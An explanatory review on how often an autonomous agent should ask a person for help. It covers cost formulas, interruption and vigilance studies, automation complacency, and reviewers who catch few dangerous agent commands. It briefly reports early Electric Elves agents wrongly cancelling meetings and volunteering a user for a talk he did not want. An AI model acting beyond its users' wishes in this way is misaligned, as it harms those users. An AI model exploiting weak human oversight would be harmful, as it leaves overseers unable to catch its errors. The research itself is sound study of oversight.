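# The human cost of intervention in shared control: how often an autonomous agent should ask for help

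## What a request for help costs and when it pays

In shared control, a person and an autonomous agent can each act on, or take over, the same task. A driver shares control with a car that steers itself on the motorway, and a programmer shares it with a software agent that writes and runs code. The agent sometimes requests help, which means asking the person for an answer, an approval or a takeover. A request may prevent an error, but it also takes some of the person's time and attention, and a person who gets too many requests may stop reading them closely.

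An agent that pays a small firm's supplier invoices might match each invoice to an order, prepare the payment, and then either send the money or first ask the firm's bookkeeper to approve it. This is supervisory control, the form of shared control in which the agent does the work while a person monitors it and sometimes steps in. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) traces the term "supervisory control" to a 1967 article by Ferrell and Sheridan on operating a robot from a distance. The paper itself defines shared control more narrowly, requiring the person and robot to act together, as when a driver and a car both apply force to the steering wheel. It uses "traded control" for cases where control passes back and forth. The broader sense of shared control covers both and better suits the subject of asking for help, since a request is a point at which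 control may change hands.

How much the bookkeeper has to do depends on the agent's level of autonomy. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four levels and assigns a separate human cost to each. At the lowest level, the bookkeeper pays the invoice by hand. At the second, the agent needs approval before it pays. At the third, the agent pays while the bookkeeper watches and can override it. At the highest, the agent pays without anyone else involved. Basich and colleagues expect the human cost to fall as autonomy rises, but their model does not require it to.

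Workload is the demand a task places on a person's limited mental capacity. Hart (2006) points out in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* that it can be extremely high even during dull monitoring, when there is little to do. Hart helped to create NASA-TLX, the most familiar questionnaire for measuring workload. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. They also compare the scales in pairs, choosing the one that matters more to their idea of workload, and these choices set the weights for an overall score, usually reported from 0 to 100. Many researchers skip the weighting and average the raw ratings. Hart looked at 29 studies that compared the two versions and found that the raw average was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. There is no agreed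 score at which workload becomes too high, so researchers can use the scale to tell whether one way of asking for help is more tiring than another, but not whether either is acceptable.

### The costs of one request

A request for help interrupts whatever else the person was doing. The bookkeeper breaks off from the monthly accounts and afterwards has to find the place again. Experiments on interrupted work have measured this loss. Understanding and answering the request also takes time, because the bookkeeper has to open the invoice, find the order and compare the two. Meanwhile, the agent is delayed, along with anything that depends on the payment, such as a supplier's next delivery.

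Requests for help can also make people review later requests less carefully. A bookkeeper who has approved forty correct invoices in a row may barely look at the forty-first. Something similar seems to happen in software teams. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that as 400 people gained experience reviewing code from AI agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer comments.

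It helps to count these burdens separately, because a request can impose one without the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) assigns separate penalties to notifying the person, the time the person spends answering, and each period in which the task stays unfinished. If the invoice agent asks about a missing order number and then finds it in old records, it can withdraw the question. The bookkeeper has still been notified but doesn't have to answer. An agent with other invoices to process also loses less by waiting than one that has to stop.

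### The break-even rule

Let *p* be the probability that the agent is about to make an error, and *L* the loss if it does. Let *h* be the catch rate, the probability that a person who is asked notices a real error and corrects it in time, and let *c* be the total cost of asking. If the agent goes ahead alone, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, only the errors that slip past the person remain, an expected loss of *p* × (1 − *h*) × *L*, but the firm also pays *c*. Asking is worthwhile when

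*p* × *h* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that 2% of the agent's payments are wrong, that a wrong payment costs the firm $500, and that a request costs $2.50, which is three minutes of a bookkeeper's time at $50 an hour. If the bookkeeper's catch rate is 0.9, each request prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × $500 = $9.00, for a net gain of $6.50. If the catch rate is only 0.15, each request prevents an average loss of $1.50, so the firm loses $1.00 on average whenever the agent asks. Asking breaks even at a catch rate of 0.25.

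A catch rate of 0.15 is close to what Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports for 1,053 paid testers, who caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands that a coding agent asked them to approve.

The size of *L* depends on how easily someone can undo the error. One phone call may recover a duplicate payment to a regular supplier, but money sent to a fraudster is probably lost. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents a method that accounts for this by comparing the benefit of asking a clarifying question with the benefit of acting at once and letting the user correct the result. The method achieved greater task success with fewer questions than the alternatives tested, including methods that choose questions by how much uncertainty they remove.

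So far the person can only help. In practice the bookkeeper will sometimes reject a payment that was correct. Let *f* be the probability of wrongly overruling a correct action and *M* the loss that follows, perhaps a late fee. The condition becomes

*p* × *h* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M* > *c*.

The new term can be large even when *f* is small, because 98% of requests are about payments with nothing wrong. If a wrongly blocked payment also costs $500, the careful bookkeeper (catch rate 0.9) is no longer worth asking once *f* exceeds about 1.3%.

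*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) works through a similar case with unreliable answers. A simulated robot arm has failed at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. The right repair carries a penalty of 1 unit, a wrong repair adds 10, and a question adds 3. The simulated person gives the true cause 80% of the time, an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and a wrong cause 5% of the time. If the robot's diagnoses are right 40% of the time, its expected penalty is 7.0 units if it acts and 5.4 if it asks. At 80% accuracy the figures are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The two options break even at about 59% accuracy. When the penalty for a question rises from 3 units to 6, the break-even point drops to 24%, and at 10 units the robot should never ask. Pathak and Krishna also tested open vision-language models on this choice. The models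 did not follow this calculation unprompted, and their rates of asking hardly changed when the penalty for a question changed fourfold.

### Why the catch rate and the cost keep moving

The rule considers one request at a time and treats *h* and *c* as fixed, but both vary. The bookkeeper's catch rate, *h*, depends on how many requests came before and how much time there is to look. Drivers asked to take back the wheel, for example, may have only seconds. The cost, *c*, depends on what the request interrupts.

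Suppose the agent handles 1,000 payments in a month, of which 20 are wrong. It can identify 100 risky payments that contain 10 of the errors, and the other 10 are scattered among the remaining 900. If it asks only about the risky payments and the bookkeeper catches 90% of the errors there, the firm avoids $4,500 in losses and spends $250 on requests, a gain of $4,250. At the same catch rate, each request about the other 900 would avoid $5.00 in losses on average and cost $2.50, so under the rule the agent should ask about those too. But if the tenfold increase in requests lowers the catch rate to 30% for all of them, the bookkeeper catches 6 errors instead of 9, the requests cost $2,500, and the gain falls to $500.

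Each extra request passed the test, but together they left the firm worse off because the test did not include how much each request reduced the bookkeeper's attention to the others. In this example, asking about everything is the better policy only if the catch rate, *h*, stays above 0.675. A designer cannot know whether it will without measuring how *h* falls as requests accumulate.

### Horvitz: act, ask or do nothing

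In the 1990s, researchers began using expected value to decide when software should ask the user. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype that worked alongside the Outlook email program. LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to look at the calendar or schedule an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in a draft appointment without asking.

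Horvitz began with two options, acting and not acting, and gave a value between 0 and 1 to each of four outcomes, defined by whether the software acts and whether the user wants the service. As the probability that the user wants the service rises, the expected value of acting rises and that of not acting falls. Acting has the higher expected value when this probability exceeds a threshold of *a* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the harm of acting when the user does not want the service and *b* is the benefit of acting when the user does.

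A question adds a third line. It usually does less harm than an unwanted action and less good than a wanted one, so it is the best choice at intermediate probabilities, and there are now two thresholds. As an invented example, suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants the service and 0 if not, doing nothing is worth 0.3 and 1 in the same two cases, and asking is worth 0.85 and 0.75. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants the service is below 0.31, ask if it is between 0.31 and 0.83, and act if it is higher. If both values of asking fall by 0.2 because the user is concentrating on something else, asking is best only between 0.56 and 0.61, and a slightly larger reduction removes that range altogether.

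Horvitz wrote that these values shift with the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating deeply on another task, which raises the threshold for acting. The threshold is lower for a user in a hurry, who loses more when the software fails to help. Horvitz also measured how long people stayed on a message before they called up the scheduling service. They stayed longer on longer messages, so he made LookOut wait longer before offering help with those. If a user ignored a question, LookOut waited for a period that depended on the estimated probability and then withdrew.

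The upper threshold is the break-even rule expressed as how sure the agent must be to act without asking. The invoice agent should pay without asking only when it is more than 99.4% sure of being right if it works with the careful bookkeeper, or more than 96.7% sure if it works with the careless one. Horvitz had a working prototype and timing data from several users, but did not report testing whether people did better with the thresholds than without them. The equations also have no term for wrong or late answers.

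### Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe: when the answer comes late

Late answers from users were the main problem in the Electric Elves, a system of office assistants at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the failures and the response to them. Each researcher had a software agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. The user usually knew best whether they would be on time for a meeting, but might not be available to tell Friday.

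The first version of Friday learned from users' past choices what to do and when to hand a decision over to them. It then waited indefinitely for a reply, while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers changed it to decide for itself after five minutes without a reply. That version failed badly in round-the-clock use. One user's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. Another received no reply in time and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. A third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Tambe's own Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give.

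A fixed time limit for replies could hardly have worked, because response times varied so much. Users took five minutes on average to answer a dialog box on their workstation, an hour to answer on a handheld device, and about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If replies arrive at a constant average rate, as Scerri and colleagues assume in their calculations, 63% of workstation replies but only 8% of handheld replies come within five minutes.

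Their model lets Friday take a sequence of actions instead of choosing once between asking and acting. Friday can ask, wait, postpone the meeting to allow more time for a reply, and take the decision back. For each time the user might reply, the model subtracts the cost of waiting until then from the quality of the decision, and multiplies the result by the probability of a reply at that time. It then adds up these values. Friday should take control back once the expected cost of waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the user's judgement over its own.

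For a small meeting with the user in the office, the calculated value was 14.8 for deciding alone, −277 for asking and waiting without limit, and 41.9 for asking but eventually taking the decision back. For a large meeting with an absent user who had only a passive part, asking and then taking the decision back scored 14.6, the same as never asking. The user was unlikely to answer before the delay became too harmful, though their judgement was no worse in that case.

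Scerri and colleagues turned the model into a planner that looked ahead over 2,800 possible states for each meeting and could not postpone the same meeting more than three times. Between June and December 2000, the agents served about ten users and monitored nearly 700 meetings. None of the four kinds of failure recurred after the change. The researchers made this before-and-after comparison within their own group and without a control condition, but the original failures were so blatant that their disappearance counts as real evidence.

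Higher stakes can call for fewer questions, though the break-even rule may seem to imply the opposite. In one of their simulations, the researchers raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, and Friday at first asked more often and then less. When the penalty was low, Friday could decide alone because its mistakes did little harm. It also asked less when the penalty was very high, because the risk of getting no reply was too great.

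Some users wanted certain decisions kept out of the calculation, so Scerri and colleagues let them forbid particular actions. Some barred Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, or from making any decision alone in certain situations. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) holds more generally that an expected benefit, however large, should not make up for a missing authorisation. A firm might insist that the bookkeeper approve every payment to a new bank account, even where *p* × *h* × *L* comes to less than $2.50.

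## Experiments on interrupted work

An interruption usually begins with an alert. The person switches away from the main task, deals with the interruption and then returns. Researchers often measure how hard the return was by the resumption lag, which is the time from the end of the interruption until the person resumes the main task.

Some people never return to the task that was interrupted. McFarlane's *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (2002) describes a Northwest Airlines crew at Detroit who broke off their preflight checklist when air traffic control called with new taxiing instructions and a wind shear warning. They did not go back to the checklist, took off without setting the flaps properly, and crashed.

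### Losing one's place

Even a very short interruption can make people lose their place in a task. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) had 300 university students repeat a cycle of seven steps whose initials spelled UNRAVEL. Each step was a simple choice about characters on the screen, such as whether one was underlined or italic (U) or whether one was red or yellow (R). The students had to remember which step came next. About every six steps, a box appeared and they had to type a short code before continuing.

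Students took 4.4 seconds on average to type a four-character code. They then went to the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% later in the run. Two-letter codes took 2.8 seconds, and the error rate was 4.3% just afterward and 2.0% later. That is about one extra error for every 25 longer interruptions and one for every 43 shorter ones.

The interruptions made the students lose their place but did not make them worse at the steps themselves. When they went to the right step, they chose the right answer as often as before, and the effect had gone by the second step after an interruption. Their first response took only slightly longer after the longer interruptions (3.04 seconds, against 2.73 normally), and the shorter ones caused no delay. Measuring only resumption lag would therefore have missed most of the harm.

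*Opportune moments for task interruptions* (2025) describes one explanation, in which people find the next step by recalling the last one they completed. During an interruption, that memory fades towards the strength of older ones, so they may recall the wrong step. Fading over time cannot be the full explanation, because the 2.8-second interruptions lasted no longer than an ordinary step. Altmann and colleagues think that shifting attention away, even briefly, cuts off the mental cues that lead from one step to the next.

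### The long way back

In offices, people can take much longer to return to an interrupted task. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged 2,267 hours of computer use by 27 Microsoft employees over two weeks. The employees received about four email alerts and three instant-message alerts an hour. They switched to the program that sent the alert within 15 seconds for 41% of email alerts and 71% of instant-message alerts.

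When the employees responded immediately to an email alert, the diversion lasted about nine and a half minutes on average. Once they had begun to return to their earlier work, they took another 16 minutes 33 seconds on average to resume it. For instant messages, the diversion averaged about eight minutes and the resumption 10 minutes 58 seconds. People who had gone to read one email tended to deal with others too, opening messages at seven times their usual rate. They also took longer to return to a window that other windows had mostly covered. The times varied widely, and after 27% of alerts more than two hours passed before people returned to the window they had been using.

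The alerts were probably not responsible for all of this. When employees left an email alert for a while and switched at a moment of their own choosing, they took 15 minutes 50 seconds to resume, almost as long as after an immediate response. They may also have been doing other useful work in the meantime. But even a much smaller loss would matter. The careful bookkeeper in the invoice example saves the firm $6.50 per request after the cost of answering, which would pay for 7.8 minutes of the bookkeeper's time. If the bookkeeper also lost eight minutes refocusing after each request, asking would lose the firm money.

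### Faster work under more stress

Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that interrupted people can work faster. Their 48 participants, most of them German university students, played a human resources manager answering emails after a holiday. Each participant answered three sets of 12 emails, one of them without interruptions. During the other two, a "supervisor" telephoned or messaged about every two minutes with a question, either about human resources or about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

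Participants took 22.8 minutes without interruptions, 20.3 minutes with related questions and 20.6 minutes with unrelated ones, not counting the time spent on the interruptions. Interrupted participants made no more errors and were just as polite, though they wrote slightly shorter emails. They also reported more stress, frustration and effort on 20-point scales adapted from NASA-TLX, with an added question about stress. The average stress rating rose from 6.9 without interruptions to 9.5 with related questions and 9.1 with unrelated ones, and frustration rose from 4.7 to about 6.5 in both cases.

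Mark and colleagues suggest that people who expect interruptions work faster to make up for the time they will lose. Participants may still have been slow to return to the emails each time, with faster work afterwards hiding the delay. A firm that counted only minutes spent on the main task would conclude that these interruptions had saved it two minutes per set, and would record that part of the cost of asking as negative. But the interruptions also put participants under more strain, and the experiment gives no way to convert that strain into minutes or money. It was also too short to show whether people adapt or wear out.

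Longer studies make it harder to tell cause from effect. *The Cost of Email Use in the Workplace* (2016) followed 40 office workers for two working weeks with computer logs, biosensors and daily surveys. The more time they spent on email, the more stressed they were and the less productive they felt. Email may have caused the stress, or stressful jobs may involve more email.

The gain in speed does not hold for every task. In *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, Conard and Marsh gave 110 undergraduates a jigsaw puzzle. Those left alone finished 26% faster than those interrupted once and 30% faster than those interrupted several times. One possible reason is that people in a hurry can shorten an email but still have to place every piece of a jigsaw.

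### Waiting for a natural break

The same number of interruptions can do more or less damage depending on when they come. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people a series of half-minute tasks, such as adding numbers or answering questions about a passage. The participants also had 20-second side tasks, either choosing a headline for a news story or deciding whether to trade a share. Half the participants got the side tasks in the middle of the main tasks, and the other half got them between the main tasks.

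Both groups therefore did the same work, but those interrupted in the middle took 3% to 27% longer, depending on the task, and made twice as many errors. They were also 31% to 106% more annoyed, and their anxiety rose twice as much. The usual explanation is that mental workload drops briefly between one piece of work and the next. In this experiment, a system could have avoided much of the harm by delaying interruptions by a few seconds.

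Later results are more mixed. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* describes a 2004 experiment by Adamczyk and Bailey in which well-timed interruptions reduced annoyance and frustration but did not make it easier to resume the task. In the paper's own experiment, 48 psychology students learned sequences of six short steps, which people tend to remember as two groups of three. Interruptions did less harm before the fourth step, where the second group begins, than before the third. They also did less harm before the second step than before the third, even though the break before the second step falls inside a group. The researchers had expected this second difference in only one of the two kinds of sequence they used, but found it in both. Some breaks are evidently better for interruptions than others, but it is hard to predict which.

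### McFarlane's four methods

An agent that needs help can interrupt at once, let the person choose the moment, leave the timing to software, or interrupt on a fixed schedule. McFarlane calls these methods immediate, negotiated, mediated and scheduled, and compared them in an experiment with 36 people. The participants played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from a building. Each diplomat had to bounce three times to reach safety. In each trial of four and a half minutes, 59 diplomats jumped and 80 small tasks arrived, in which the player had to match a shape or a colour. These tasks covered the game, which continued out of sight.

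| Method | When the matching tasks appeared | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | As soon as they arrived | Players did them promptly | Most switching and most matching errors |
| Negotiated | When the player chose, after a brief flash | Players saved the most diplomats | Players did the matching tasks late or not at all |
| Mediated | When few diplomats were on screen, or too many tasks had built up | Players completed most matching tasks | Players saved no more diplomats than with the immediate method |
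| Scheduled | Every 25 seconds | Least switching | Players saved the fewest diplomats |

One participant saved 80 of 118 diplomats when there were no matching tasks, but 65 with the negotiated method, 46 with the immediate method, 46 with the mediated method, and 39 with the scheduled method. McFarlane concluded that negotiation is the best general choice, except where small delays in dealing with the interruption matter a great deal, in which case the interruption should be immediate. Only 17 of the 36 participants ranked negotiation first.

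Scheduling probably did poorly largely because of the game's design. Players had to clear a pile of matching tasks while diplomats they couldn't see kept falling, whereas a bookkeeper can safely leave the monthly accounts to answer questions. A daily batch of questions might suit the bookkeeper very well if the suppliers can wait, and the agent could drop any question it had answered for itself in the meantime.

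### Estimating the cost from sensors and calendars

McFarlane's mediator estimated how busy people were by counting the diplomats on the screen. Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, tried to estimate this for ordinary office work. Their software recorded a person's typing, mouse movements, programs in use and calendar meetings. A microphone picked up conversation, and a camera detected whether the person was facing the screen. The participants later watched videos of themselves at work and marked each period as one of low, medium or high cost of interruption. They could also price each level by stating how much they would pay to avoid an interruption such as a telephone call or an on-screen alert.

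From these records the software learned to estimate the probability of each level at a given moment. The expected cost of an interruption is then

Σ *p*(*I* | *E*) × *u*(*D*, *I*),

where *I* is the level, *E* is the evidence from the sensors and calendar, *D* is the kind of interruption, and *u* is the price the person put on it at that level. The sum runs over all the levels.

Suppose the bookkeeper would pay $0.50 to avoid a question at a low-cost moment, $2 at a medium-cost one and $6 at a high-cost one. If the probabilities of these moments are 60%, 30% and 10%, the expected cost of interrupting is $1.50. If they are 10%, 30% and 60%, it is $4.25. With the $2.50 for answering, the totals are $4.00 and $6.75, so a question that prevents an average loss of $6.00 is worth asking only in the first case.

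Horvitz and Apacible reported detailed results for two people, each recorded for five hours. The software identified the right level 73% of the time for one and 64% for the other. Always guessing the person's most common level would have been right 53% and 37% of the time. Most of the improvement came from data on computer activity, and without the camera and microphone the software was still right 69% and 63% of the time.

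These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. The researchers cut the recordings into two-second slices and randomly set aside 15% for testing, so the training data usually included the moments just before and after each test slice. The first person's level changed only 202 times in 9,384 slices, which makes neighbouring slices a strong clue. A test on recordings from a new day would have been harder. Models also transferred badly between people. When the researchers swapped them, accuracy was 28% and 32%, worse than the simple guess. A model trained on three people did better, at 55% and 66%.

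People also have to supply the training data. Horvitz, Koch and Apacible's *BusyBody* replaced the video sessions with occasional questions about how interruptible the user was, so the system had to interrupt people to learn when to avoid interrupting them.

### Interruptions by AI assistants

Recent experiments with AI assistants also suggest that timing matters. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) tested a programming assistant that offered unprompted help at moments chosen to suit the work. According to *Precision Proactivity* (2025), such assistance reduced the time programmers spent interpreting information but disrupted their workflow more, especially when the assistant's actions were unclear or badly timed.

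*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites two results that favour better timing. In a study of 65 people by Chen and colleagues, 90% preferred an assistant that took account of what the programmer was doing, against 47% for one that was persistently present. Al Awad and colleagues used feedback to delay AI code suggestions, and the share that programmers accepted rose from 4.9% to 18.6%. However, neither preference nor acceptance measures how well people did the work that was interrupted.

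Some newer research leaves out the interrupted work. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), which studies budgets for how often an agent may interrupt, used simulated users and had two annotators rate pairs of conversations for burden. Neither the simulated users nor the annotators had another task to return to. *Souffleur* (2026), which concerns displays for spoken conversations with AI, reports that there are no known measurements of how people resume a conversation with a voice agent after an interruption.

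### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most of these experiments measured the damage to the main task and gave the interruption no real value. When an agent asks for help, the quality of the answer matters as well. McFarlane did measure errors on the interrupting task, and players made the most matching errors when the matching tasks appeared immediately. But they also attempted more matching tasks, and their error rate per attempt was significantly higher only in comparison with the scheduled method.

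Laboratory participants often have to respond to interruptions at once, whereas the Microsoft employees put off more than half of their email alerts. Offices also contain reminders of unfinished work, such as an open document with the cursor where the person left it. Altmann and colleagues suggest that people with richer displays can use them to work out where they were. Doing so would take time but prevent errors, which may be why many earlier experiments found longer resumption lags but no more mistakes.

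The effect of an interruption also depends on the kind of work. *Measuring the after-effects of disruption on task performance* (2017) found that interruptions of 30 seconds to two minutes impaired reading, visual search and monitoring, but by different amounts. In *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process*, interruptions had no overall effect on the quality of people's choices. Altmann and colleagues point out that an interruption can even reduce errors if the person's attention to a monotonous task would otherwise have drifted.

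## Watching automation that rarely fails

An agent that hardly ever asks for help causes few interruptions, but the person has to spot its mistakes unprompted. The bookkeeper might keep a list of payments on the screen while the agent works through them, and step in when one looks wrong. This may not be easier than answering questions all day, because, as Hart points out, workload can be extremely high during dull monitoring. Experiments since the 1940s have also shown that people quickly get worse at monitoring.

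### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the faint blips that indicated German submarines. Despite long training and strong reasons to pay attention, they missed more blips as a flight went on. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why.

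Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, the Clock Test, and published his results in 1948. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face in equal steps, one per second. Now and then it skipped a step, which the participant had to report. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, puts the rate at 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one every 100 seconds. Participants watched for one hour, two hours, or two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

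People watching for rare events detect fewer of them as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter written with tank crews in mind, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of a two-hour watch. In later experiments, at least half of the loss usually came within 15 minutes. *The vigilance decrement* (2025) reproduces curves from three laboratories. Detections fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

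People who took the half-hour break recovered completely. Mackworth also had some participants listen for a telephone while they watched. This made them perform worse overall, but they improved sharply when the phone rang after an hour with a message encouraging them to try harder. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Interruptions mostly did harm in the previous section's experiments, but those people already had work that needed their attention.

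Researchers still disagree about what declines during a watch. Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a signal from its background, from criterion, which is how much evidence they want before reporting one. In many experiments, detections and false reports both fell while sensitivity held steady, so people had apparently become more reluctant to report anything. Sensitivity seems to fall mainly under hard conditions, such as faint signals or a rapid stream of events. *The vigilance decrement* suggests that people may instead look away or daydream for part of the watch, which would also reduce both kinds of report and produce much the same data.

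Reluctance can be reasonable. With *p*, *L* and *M* as in the break-even rule, a bookkeeper should object to a payment only when the evidence favours an error by a factor of more than

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*M* / *L*).

Suppose that blocking a correct payment costs as much as letting a wrong one through, and that 2% of payments are wrong. A suspicious detail then justifies an objection only if it is at least 49 times as common among wrong payments as among correct ones. If the agent improves until only 0.2% of payments are wrong, the detail must be at least 499 times as common. Even a fully attentive bookkeeper should then let a larger share of the errors through.

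### Constant and variable reliability

Mackworth's basic test gave people nothing else to do, whereas people who supervise automation usually have other work. US aviation investigators already had a category for incidents involving complacency, which here means checking automation less when it has so far been reliable. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance, from two experiments with 40 people in total. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had described the main experiment in more detail, with results from 24 people.

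Participants had three flying tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a target centred, and they switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. The automation handled the third task, which was watching four meters. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the meters moved off centre. Usually the automation detected the fault, a red light came on, and the fault cleared within four seconds. When the automation missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to see the fault and press the right key. After that the fault cleared by itself, so anyone who missed it never found out.

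For one group, the automation's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) in every ten-minute block for half the group, and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the other half. For the other group, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Both groups therefore faced an average of 4.5 missed faults per block. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions, and the automation stopped working for the last 20 minutes.

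The researchers told all participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. They also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

The two groups' detection rates did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in each of the 11 blocks that followed. After the fourth block, people whose automation varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. The detection rate of those whose automation had constant reliability stayed low until the automation stopped working, then rose, but never reached the other group's level.

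Working automation can hide large differences in how well people catch faults. If the automation catches 87.5% of faults, a person who catches 80% of the rest brings the total to 97.5%, and a person who catches only 20% of them brings it to 90%. If the automation stops and each person keeps catching faults at the same rate, the totals fall to 80% and 20%.

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People form a view of a device when they first use it, and stop revising that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. Someone with steady automation therefore decides early how much watching it needs, while someone whose automation is good for ten minutes and poor for the next ten has to keep checking.

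Frequent failures apparently did not keep people alert. People whose automation stayed at 56.25% reliability had to find 70 faults it missed before the final breakdown, compared with 45 for people with variable reliability, yet they did no better than those whose automation stayed at 87.5%. Each half of the group was so small that a difference could easily have gone undetected. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites other research in which people detected more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

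In the 1993 article, people detected failures very efficiently when the meters were their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. So they probably missed failures in the main experiment because their attention was on the joystick and the fuel.

Automation that misses one fault in eight does not fail rarely. At 99% reliability, these participants would have had about one missed fault to find per hour. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could be a problem at that level too, but the experiment did not test reliability that high.

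### Handing the task back for ten minutes

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested a remedy with a similar set of tasks. Participants worked for three half-hour sessions while automation handled the engine task. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only participants who had been monitoring badly did so. Control groups kept the automation throughout.

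All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then worked manually for ten minutes detected significantly more afterward. The experiment ended 40 minutes after the manual work, so it cannot show how long the improvement would have lasted.

This gives some requests a value that the break-even rule leaves out. If a request also makes the person more likely to notice later errors, asking is worthwhile when

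*p* × *h* × *L* + *n* × *q* × *g* × *L* > *c*,

where *n* is the number of later actions that the person watches, *q* is the share of those that are wrong, and *g* is the resulting rise in the person's detection rate. Suppose the agent is about to make 500 payments, 10 of them wrong, while the bookkeeper looks on. It first hands over 50 payments that are certainly correct. At $2.50 each they cost $125 and catch nothing. But they pay for themselves if they raise the bookkeeper's detection rate by just 2.5 percentage points, because each extra error noticed saves $500.

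Extra requests sharpen attention here, whereas they wore down the bookkeeper's attention in the earlier example of 1,000 payments. Presumably the effect depends on how many requests the person already gets and reverses somewhere between almost none and hundreds. The 1996 experiment tested only one amount of manual work, so we can't tell from it where the reversal happens.

The result also may not apply to single approvals, because a person who runs the engine display by hand has to search for faults, whereas a person can click "approve" without looking. The change of activity may itself have helped, as the break did in Mackworth's experiment, and the control groups had no such change. Still, *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports a related effect. People who first practise with frequent signals later detect more than people who practise with rare ones, even if the signals then become rare.

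More recent evidence also favours having people and automation exchange tasks as conditions change. Johnson, in *Teaming with Technology*, combined studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that such exchanges reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety.

### When the automation stops

A person who notices a failure may then have to take over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice people need for this. Manual skill fades without use, and so does the sense of what a process is doing, which operators acquire by controlling it. Designers automate the parts they can and leave people the rest, often the hardest parts. The automation is also most likely to fail when something unusual is happening, so the person who takes over needs more skill than an ordinary operator but has had less practice. Bainbridge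 concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

Short spells of automation seem to do no such damage. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, 18 people alternated between doing a task by hand and leaving it to automation for ten minutes, four times over. They were not significantly worse when they went back to manual control, although they had not followed the automation closely. They reported half of its small deviations in the joystick task and only a quarter of those in fuel management. Bainbridge's argument concerns skills that people lose over much longer periods, which a short laboratory experiment cannot test.

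The out-of-the-loop problem is poor performance by someone who has to take over from automation. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the view that this problem gets worse as the degree of automation (DOA) rises. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of them co-wrote.

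Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out. One system has a higher degree of automation than another if it does more of the work at a given stage or takes on later stages. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. Tau is +1 if a measure rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

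| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
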